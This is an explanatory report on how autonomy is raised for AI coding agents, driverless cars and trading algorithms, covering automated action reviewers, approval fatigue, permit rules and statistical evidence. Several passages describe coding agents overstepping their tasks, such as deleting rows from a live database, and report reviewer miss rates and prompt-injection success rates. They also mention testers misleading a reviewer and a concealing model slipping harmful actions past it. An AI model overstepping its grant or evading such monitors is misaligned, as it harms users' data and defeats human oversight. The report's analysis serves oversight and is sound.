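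Later tests mostly measured resistance to attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic says the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it was given more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic. But the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate on the 52 cases of real overreach. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new figure for those cases.

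Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% with no reviewer, so the test can't show much about what the reviewer adds. A reviewer's effect was easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

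### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from May and June 2026, before the default changed. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

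These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often because they tend to run longer, but they might also be flagged less often.

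Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or worked on less delicate projects. Anthropic found a lower rate of harm in auto mode at every level of severity, but the same selection problems affect every level. The result is encouraging, though it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Codex, Copilot and Cursor

OpenAI released its own reviewer for Codex in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three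 it stopped and asked the user.

The user therefore gets three requests instead of 720, although the ratio depends on how the sandbox is set up. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On synthetic cases of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look safe or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

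OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap leaves the scope unchanged but raises the level of autonomy. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can read the results of tool calls and look up missing information. This gives it more context but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results.

In October, GitHub made a similar feature, assisted permissions, generally available for its Copilot agent. According to GitHub (2026), a language model approves requests that it classes as clearly safe and sends the rest straight to the user. Claude Code and Codex instead let the agent look for another approach first. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* that nobody outside GitHub can say how well the feature works, because the company has published neither the model's rules nor how often people override it.

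Cursor, another coding tool, has a reviewer that can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. The four reviewers can't be ranked by their error rates because they review different actions and the companies tested them in different ways.

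Their starting settings are easier to compare. The table's entries for Codex and Copilot come from Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers both agents in VS Code.

| Product | Who starts with the reviewer on | How others get it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Users on recent versions who haven't chosen another mode | By accepting a one-time offer or switching modes | Any user; administrators can remove it |
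| Cursor | New users | Existing users turn it on in settings | Existing users, by leaving it off |
| Codex | Nobody | By selecting it | Any user, by not selecting it |
| Copilot | Nobody, unless an organization makes it the default | By selecting it and confirming a warning | Any user; administrators can disable it |

Cursor's approach spares existing users a change they didn't ask for, though new users still get a level they may never have considered. Copilot's warning appears when someone first selects assisted permissions in VS Code, so the user at least has to make a decision. GitHub was also careful with a more consequential power, Copilot's ability to approve proposed code changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the feature is off by default and that an administrator has to authorize it.

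### Software updates in cars and limits in trading

Carmakers can also change how closely a system supervises the driver after the car is sold. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot, its Level 2 system, might not have checked driver attention well enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and could block drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention from using the steering feature. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024 after further crashes. It noted that, according to Tesla, part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse. People often leave default settings unchanged, so many owners may never have turned that part on.

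Tesla has loosened its checks by software update as well. In mid-2024, it changed its more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to check attention mainly with a camera that watches the driver's face, instead of regularly requiring the driver to put a little force on the steering wheel. In December 2025, Elon Musk said that a newer version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel. Neither change altered the system's official level or the driver's duty to watch the road.

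Trading algorithms start with no access to the market. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that provides access to an exchange must set credit or capital limits in advance and block any order that would exceed them. The broker must also control these limits itself, so a trading software supplier can't raise them by releasing a new version. Some less important settings still apply by default, as they do under Barclays' terms.

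### The case against raising levels by default

The main objection to Anthropic making auto mode the default is about consent. Vonk writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he had moved all his own work into auto mode by June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences. He considers the new default different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

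Companies face a further problem, because the person who sees the notice may not be the person responsible for the risk. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, warns that teams may now have weaker safeguards "without anyone signing off on it". This is somewhat overstated, since administrators could set a different default and Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators in advance. But on Team plans, the in-product notice went to the programmer, who may have no authority to accept a risk to customers' data.

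Vendors also have a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that Team and Enterprise users who turn it on ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also ran or commissioned the safety tests. The results may still be right, but independent tests would be more convincing.

Manual approval was also a default, and it was already failing. Users approved nearly every prompt, and in a test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Many users had also weakened the old safeguards themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% had used the mode that skips nearly all checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One had permanently approved a command that started a second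 agent with no checks. For people like these, an automated reviewer is probably an improvement.

This reply is a strong defense of the reviewer but a weaker one of the default. People who had made the mode without checks their default kept it and were only offered a switch, while the new default moved people who hadn't chosen a mode. Some of those moved had been approving everything without looking, and they are probably safer now. Others had been reading each prompt carefully, and in March Anthropic itself thought auto mode might be a step backward for them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but this advice comes at the end of a long announcement, and many of the people affected by the default will never read it.

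Anthropic could have asked everyone to choose between the two modes at the start of their next session, with neither preselected. Claude Code already asks people who have set a different default whether they want to switch. Asking the rest would have added a prompt that some people would have clicked through without reading. But those who check every action would have had a chance to say so before the reviewer took over.

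## Raising the level by explicit authorization

Explicit authorization requires someone to apply for a higher level of autonomy, show evidence, and get approval from a person or office that can refuse, whereas a default can raise the level for people who never asked. California's DMV runs an authorization procedure for driverless vehicles, and the EU requires trading firms to run one internally. Companies that use coding agents can set one up too, but vendors don't require it.

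### California's ladder

The DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three steps that a manufacturer has to take in order:

1. Testing with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when necessary.
2. Driverless testing. For an ordinary car, the company can apply after 50,000 miles of automated driving with a safety driver. It may carry members of the public but can't charge them.
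3. Deployment. The company can apply after another 50,000 miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat.

Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules don't change, according to the law firm Covington. Level 3 cars skip the middle step because they always need a person in the driver's seat. Their makers can apply to deploy them after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

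The thresholds depend on the vehicle. The table combines the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Further miles without one | New miles to widen a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
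| Heavy truck (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each half million miles outside California, provided that they report those miles in the same detail.

The miles don't have to be free of crashes. The company submits its collisions and hard-braking events from the previous year, along with, depending on the permit, system failures or cases of vehicles getting stuck. The rules set no pass mark for any of these. The DMV must approve a complete deployment application if the testing satisfies it that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", which, as Covington points out, the rules never define.

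Much therefore depends on the safety case, which every applicant now has to describe. The California DMV defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument has to cover what happens when a part breaks and what can go wrong when every part works as designed, such as a camera misreading a shadow. It also has to cover risks from machine learning, cyberattacks and the way the company runs its fleet.

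Applicants must describe their evidence but don't have to submit all of it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also lets companies choose which engineering standards to follow, since no single standard covers a whole automated driving system. So officials mostly judge the applicant's own argument about evidence the applicant selected. They can request more information and bring in outside experts, and would probably need to do both to judge a novel system.

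Miles driven with a safety driver are also limited as evidence because the driver may prevent a crash that would have exposed a fault. California used to address this by requiring companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode switched off. The California DMV dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers only when the driver was responding to a system failure, such as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This should make the data cleaner, but a company might not count a takeover in which the equipment worked and the car was about to make a bad decision.

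### Adding roads, hours or speed

A company with a deployment permit needs the DMV's approval again before it does any of the following:

- change the vehicle's SAE level
- drive on a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph above the permit
- operate in a new area
- remove a restriction, such as one on heavy rain
- add a make or model of vehicle
- change the days or hours of operation

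Only the first of these raises the level of autonomy. Most of the others widen its scope, and the California DMV handles both kinds of change the same way.

A company that runs driverless cars on the streets of San Diego and wants to add freeways must drive 25,000 automated miles under a testing permit, update its safety case, notify the local authorities and pay $3,275. It can't deploy the cars on freeways until the DMV approves the change. The test miles must extend throughout the intended domain, but the rule doesn't specify how many must be on freeways. The DMV measures any speed increase against the approved permit, so a company can't go from 40 mph to 70 in three steps of 10.

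The DMV's 2025 proposal that vehicles must be unable to drive themselves outside the approved domain is now part of the adopted rules.

Software updates aren't on the list of changes that need approval. A company can therefore replace the software its permit was based on without applying again, although it would have to apply before putting the old software into a different model of car. There is a good reason to exempt updates, since known faults would stay on the road longer if each update required 25,000 miles of testing. California even forbids a privately owned car from driving itself until it has the latest validated safety updates. But an update can introduce a new fault, and the DMV has no routine chance to examine major updates in advance.

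Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and state authorities then approve the area where it will operate. A company that wants to add a second city can use the same vehicle approval, so the new decision concerns the local roads. California covers the vehicle and its domain in a single permit. This is more work for the applicant, but it makes one office consider whether that vehicle can handle those roads.

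### Launching a trading algorithm under caps

European trading firms authorize their own algorithms. Their procedure comes from Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which first appeared as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). The firm tests the algorithm away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must then authorize the launch (Article 5). Before the launch, the firm must also set limits on four things (Article 8):

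- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it can build up
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to

A firm that has built an algorithm to trade 400 stocks on six exchanges might start with ten stocks on one exchange, a maximum order of €20,000 and a maximum position of €200,000. If the algorithm has a fault and keeps buying when it should sell, the position can't grow beyond €200,000 as long as the limit works. The firm can raise the limits as it learns how the algorithm behaves with real money.

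The regulation doesn't set a minimum period for the caps or specify what record would justify raising them. Article 15 does require a firm's market and credit risk limits to reflect, among other things, how long it has been trading with algorithms, but again the firm decides how much weight to give that experience.

The regulation is stricter about who decides. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment, and the firm must record who made and who approved each material software change. In exceptional circumstances, the firm can make an exception for a trade that its controls have blocked, but risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it. This is sensible because the old limit still applies to the next order, whereas a programmer who answers a prompt with "don't ask again" removes the check permanently.

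Every year, the firm must also assess its algorithms, its approval procedures and its plans for disruptions (Article 9). The risk management staff write a report, internal auditors, if the firm has them, check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies identified in the report. It must also show that its systems can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. California has no equivalent yearly review for deployment permits, which stay valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the company gives them up.

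The quality of a self-assessment depends on the firm that writes it. The UK kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* covered the self-assessments of ten trading firms. According to Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the regulator found that the assessments had improved but still varied significantly in detail between firms.

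The main development in 2026 is non-binding guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The articles themselves are unchanged. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains which changes should count as material and so require new tests. Examples include new decision rules, new instruments or venues, a different data supplier and a retrained machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For the yearly assessment, CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to review the regulation article by article and explicitly consider their use of AI.

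The person who authorizes the algorithm has a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that will profit from it. The regulation partly addresses this by separating the trading desk from risk and compliance staff, who must have enough authority to challenge the traders. In-house authorization is quick, and the people deciding can know the algorithm better than an outside regulator would. California's procedure is more independent, but it would be far too slow for a trading firm that changes its software every week.

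### What administrators can set for coding agents

A company can also decide centrally how much autonomy its programmers may give to coding agents. In Claude Code, an administrator can distribute managed settings, which take priority over a programmer's own. Administrators can use them to set everyone's starting mode, remove auto mode, or block the mode that skips nearly all checks. They can also apply deny rules across the company and make Claude Code ignore permission rules that individual programmers have written. OpenAI similarly lets administrators restrict which approval policies and sandbox modes people can choose in Codex.

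These settings let a company put a ceiling on autonomy that individual users can't raise. But an administrator can raise it for everybody without showing any evidence. An administrator can allow auto mode for a thousand programmers by changing the settings, with no minimum number of test runs and no second signature unless the company has its own rule. The same is true of Copilot's ability to approve code changes, which an administrator can authorize on the first day.

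Vendors publish test results that administrators should take into account. But Anthropic's sample of harmless actions, for example, came from its own employees' work. A hospital or bank will have different code, data rules and programming habits, so the reviewer's error rates could be higher or lower there.

A company could copy the trading firms without waiting for the vendors. It might allow auto mode for one team first, only on projects with no access to live customer data, and name the person who can extend it. That person should write down in advance what result would justify extending it to other teams. Otherwise it's easy to decide in hindsight that a month without problems was enough.

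### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely, so we can look for the rate at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't rule out any rate below the bound.

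| Clean record | Failure rates it excludes |
|---|---|
| 300 software deployments | Above 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 miles | Above 1 per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 miles | Above 1 per 167,000 miles |
| 240 million miles | Above 1.25 per 100 million miles |

An agent's record of 300 deployments without trouble is still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100, which is one failure every five working days for a team that makes 20 deployments a day. The team may feel that it has seen enough, but it would need 3,000 clean deployments to exclude rates above 1 in 1,000.

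American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. A car that has driven 50,000 miles without a crash could therefore still crash 30 times as often as a human driver, and a truck that has driven 500,000 miles without one could crash three times as often. California's thresholds can't show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, but the required miles can expose gross faults and give the DMV some hard-braking events and system failures to examine, since these happen more often than crashes.

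Deaths are rarer still, at 1.26 per 100 million miles in the US in 2023, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to say with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 11 years to drive that far. A single death in *n* miles would raise the bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance to about 375 million miles. The required distance also grows as human driving gets safer. The agency's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 250 million miles without a death.

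A permit office can't reasonably require that much evidence before deployment, because companies would have to deploy the cars to collect it. But it can limit the damage while the evidence builds up, which is the purpose of caps in trading. Suppose an algorithm has completed 300 runs without a serious error, and a cap limits the loss from any one run to €10,000. The failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so the expected loss could be as high as €100 per run. If the firm raises the cap to €1 million based on the same 300 runs, the expected loss could be as high as €10,000 per run. To keep it to at most €100, the firm would need 30,000 clean runs.

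If raising an AI system's autonomy would let it do ten times as much damage, it should first have a clean record roughly ten times as long. This is the best argument for raising autonomy in steps, and it suggests how large the steps should be. Few firms could follow the rule strictly, and the damage from an irreversible disaster is hard to quantify. Still, the rule is a useful check on the common habit of moving from a small pilot to the whole company after a few good weeks.

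### What driverless cars have shown so far

Commercial service has produced far longer records than any permit test. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

That is strong evidence about serious injuries, even allowing for Waymo's interest in the result and the difficulty of choosing a fair human comparison. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because deaths are much rarer and a large difference takes more miles to detect. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only rule out death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human average. A car that avoids nine in ten serious crashes very probably prevents deaths too, but this is an inference from the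 injury figures that the number of deaths can't yet confirm.

The comparison also covered a much longer record than California's 50,000 miles, and nobody could have made it if the state had waited for proof before allowing deployment. That is one argument for the low threshold. But passengers and other road users, including people who never chose to take part, bear part of the risk of gathering that evidence.

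### When a record doesn't carry over

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its excellent record over 127 million miles came mostly from ordinary streets. That record did not show how well its cars would drive past freeway roadworks at 65 mph. According to Potter, the DMV barred the company from California freeways in November 2026 over repeated incursions into construction zones.

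The same problem can arise within a single domain. Suppose roadworks make up 1% of the miles in a company's approved area, so its 50,000 test miles include only about 500 miles of roadworks. If the system had no failures in those 500 miles, the company could exclude only failure rates above one per 167 miles of roadworks, which is a very weak assurance. The overall figure of one per 16,700 miles hides this because most of the driving was easy. An applicant would do better to report separate results for each difficult condition and drive extra miles in the conditions with the least data.

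In the preamble to its regulation on algorithmic trading, the European Commission similarly asks firms to launch an algorithm under cautious limits even if it has already succeeded on another trading venue. A different venue has different participants and order rules, and the algorithm's own orders may move prices more in a thinner market. California also sets a mileage requirement for a new domain, but at half the original amount. Half seems a fair guess for a small extension, such as a neighboring suburb, but too little for a first move onto freeways.

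A new software version makes it harder to judge how much the miles already driven count as evidence of safety. If an update only corrects a street name on the map, almost all of that evidence still applies. If the company retrains the model that decides when to brake, a strict statistician would start again from zero. That would throw away useful information, since the new model presumably shares much with the old one, but nobody knows how much. Companies can fill part of the gap by replaying old situations in simulation, and the California DMV accepts simulation data in the updated safety case for a wider permit. A simulation can show that the new version handles the situations it includes, but it is less useful for faults that nobody has thought of, and every car in the fleet receives those at the same time.

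This problem is acute for coding agents. Vendors release new models every few months and change the reviewer's rules in between, so a team could easily collect its 300 clean deployments over two models and several sets of rules. The team may also have moved from small fixes to database migrations during that time. To keep the record useful, an administrator should note the model, the version and the kind of work for each run, and count only the runs that resemble the next job. After a major model update, it also makes sense to restore the launch caps, as in trading, and raise them again once the new model has its own record. This is tedious and probably isn't worth doing for low-stakes work, but a few weeks under the old caps is worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's live database.

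## How habit raises the level without a decision

When a system's autonomy grows through habit, each step is a small approval that made sense at the time, and nobody considers the total. There is therefore no record of who approved the higher level and on what evidence, as there would be if the firm had raised it through a procedure.

Suppose a programmer starts the week with Claude Code in Manual mode. On Monday she lets the agent run the project's tests and picks "don't ask again". On Tuesday the agent keeps writing short Python scripts, so she adds a rule that allows Python. On Wednesday it asks to fetch thirty web pages, and after the tenth she approves the rest without reading the addresses. By Friday the agent can run almost any program it writes and, in practice, visit any site. She would probably have refused if asked to permit all of that on Monday.

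The Python rule widened the scope of the grant, and anyone can find it in her settings file, but her clicking raised the level without leaving any such record. A person who answers many similar prompts gradually stops looking at them, which is usually called approval fatigue.

### How the rules pile up

By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks off. Anthropic says the share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

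Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules but doesn't delete them, so a programmer who switches back to Manual mode for closer control may find her old Python rule in effect again.

Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report similar figures from one week of interactive command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Kiro asked for approval on about 15.8% of tool calls, and users said yes 97.1% of the time. That is 158 prompts and about five refusals per 1,000 tool calls. In addition, 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that lets Kiro run its tools without asking. Giri and Raina say many users turned this setting on after repeated interruptions from prompts. So a tool that asks too often may lead some users to stop reading its prompts and others to turn them off.

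### What a 97% approval rate means

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. On these figures, refusals fell by more than half, from seven in 100 to three. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference or say whether it counted the same way both times.

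A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because most prompts evidently should be approved. Automated reviewers don't get tired, and they also approve nearly everything. In a trial inside Amazon, Kiro's automated reviewer let through roughly 97% of the actions it checked, about the same share as human users. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approved 713 of 720.

An approval rate doesn't show whether people refuse the few requests they should. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careless user catches only about one bad request on average.

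### A planted command

Telling these users apart requires knowing in advance which requests are bad. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's reviewer on the same commands.

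| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers did badly and added almost nothing to the reviewer. If either could have stopped a command, 943 of the 1,053 commands would have been caught, only six more than the reviewer caught alone.

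Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. Shorter sessions therefore wouldn't have helped much. Some testers may not have recognized the danger, and others may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of the overreach. There were only 18 requests, and they concerned familiar things such as buying a lounge pass. This suggests that people answer better when they understand the request, although the two studies differ in almost every other way.

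The test differed from work on a programmer's own project. People may be more careful when their own database is at stake than when they are testing on a stranger's files. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks routine. These differences have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

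The drop from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted command appeared at a random point. If the people who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, part of the drop reflects who they were. Blocking harmless commands also couldn't lower the reviewer's score in this test, though in March the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of them.

People also defer to agents on bigger questions than single commands. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic statistical analysis. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, choosing the option it had been randomly assigned to favor. Such questions often have several reasonable answers, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the analysts may have made fewer of the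 decisions themselves than they thought.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Over longer periods, many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025, when the default still required approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

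Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Better performance may also justify the increase in autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

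The other reading is that people have become less vigilant. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* views the same data less favorably, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". There is good reason to doubt that the extra interruptions make up for the missing approvals, because a person who approves by hand can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Suppose each turn brings four prompts and the user refuses 3% of them. Over 100 turns, that user refuses 12 actions and interrupts five times, for a total of 17 stops. An experienced user on full auto-approval who interrupts in 9% of turns stops the agent nine times. The number of prompts per turn is invented, but the interruption rate alone leaves out the refusals.

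In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, though the list isn't exhaustive. An experienced user can easily notice an agent spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

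So the shift to monitoring seems real, but it is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and hard to undo.

It is also unclear how much individual users changed. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the agent presumably used it less, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may simply have changed a default they never liked.

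### Careful with code, less careful with actions

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they review an agent's work and answer its requests. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). 53% gave testing a 4 or 5, and 34% gave planning a 4 or 5.

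Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, far more than the 2.1% explained by differences between activities. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and individual patterns, such as one developer trusting an agent with tests but not documentation while another does the reverse.

If developers set autonomy mainly according to what could go wrong, the kind of work should matter more than it did in the survey. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may outweigh the stakes, and note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project instead of for each kind of work. The survey can't confirm either explanation, but a manager can't assume that two people on the same team give an agent similar freedom.

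Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't always review actions carefully before approving them. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. One difference between the two tasks is that code stays on the screen for the developer to return to, while answering a permission prompt means predicting, in the middle of other work, what a command will do.

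The 61% figure sounds worse than it is, because one type of action is enough to count and some actions don't need close review. About 36% of all respondents often approved internet access or connected tools without close review, but only 21% did so for secrets and other sensitive files. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve some of the riskiest actions without close review, including destructive commands.

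Wu and colleagues also found that developers who granted an agent more autonomy tended to review its requests less closely, with no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among people aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. People working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

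Part of the explanation may be that supervision is tiring. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). This fits the reasons for interruption in Anthropic's data.

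Many developers want more than a good success rate before they grant an agent more autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned clearer limits, a better view of what the agent does or a way to undo its mistakes.

All of these findings are self-reports from a single point in time, so the survey can't show habits forming. The sample isn't representative, and strict screening left only 203 of 583 submissions. Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for others to test, that developers review less closely as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's planted-command test supports it, with the reservations above.

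### Why repeated approval isn't a preference

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and only 47.7% said they read them carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

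People probably overstate their care in such surveys. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "allow" for the hundredth time may trust the agent, but may also be tired or in a hurry. This matters most for tools that adapt to a user's past decisions, because they can turn a habit into a standing permission.

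*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent whose evaluation included a simulated "permissive" user who approved 95% of requests. The agent inferred from that rate that the user wanted fewer check-ins, and it stopped pausing for approval of low-risk plans. Real users of Claude Code and Kiro approve about 97% of prompts, so a similar inference would treat the average user as wanting less oversight.

In *Hedwig*, the inferred preference can't remove the pause when a plan touches security-sensitive parts of a project or files in which the system has low trust. Fewer low-risk prompts might help people pay attention to the rest. But the tool could get the same benefit by asking, after forty approvals of one kind, whether the user wants to stop seeing those requests. The user might still answer without thinking, but the question would be about the grant as a whole.

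### Drivers who get used to the car

Drivers go through a similar change with Level 2 systems, even though they still have to watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, with Ian Reagan as lead author, reports that after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

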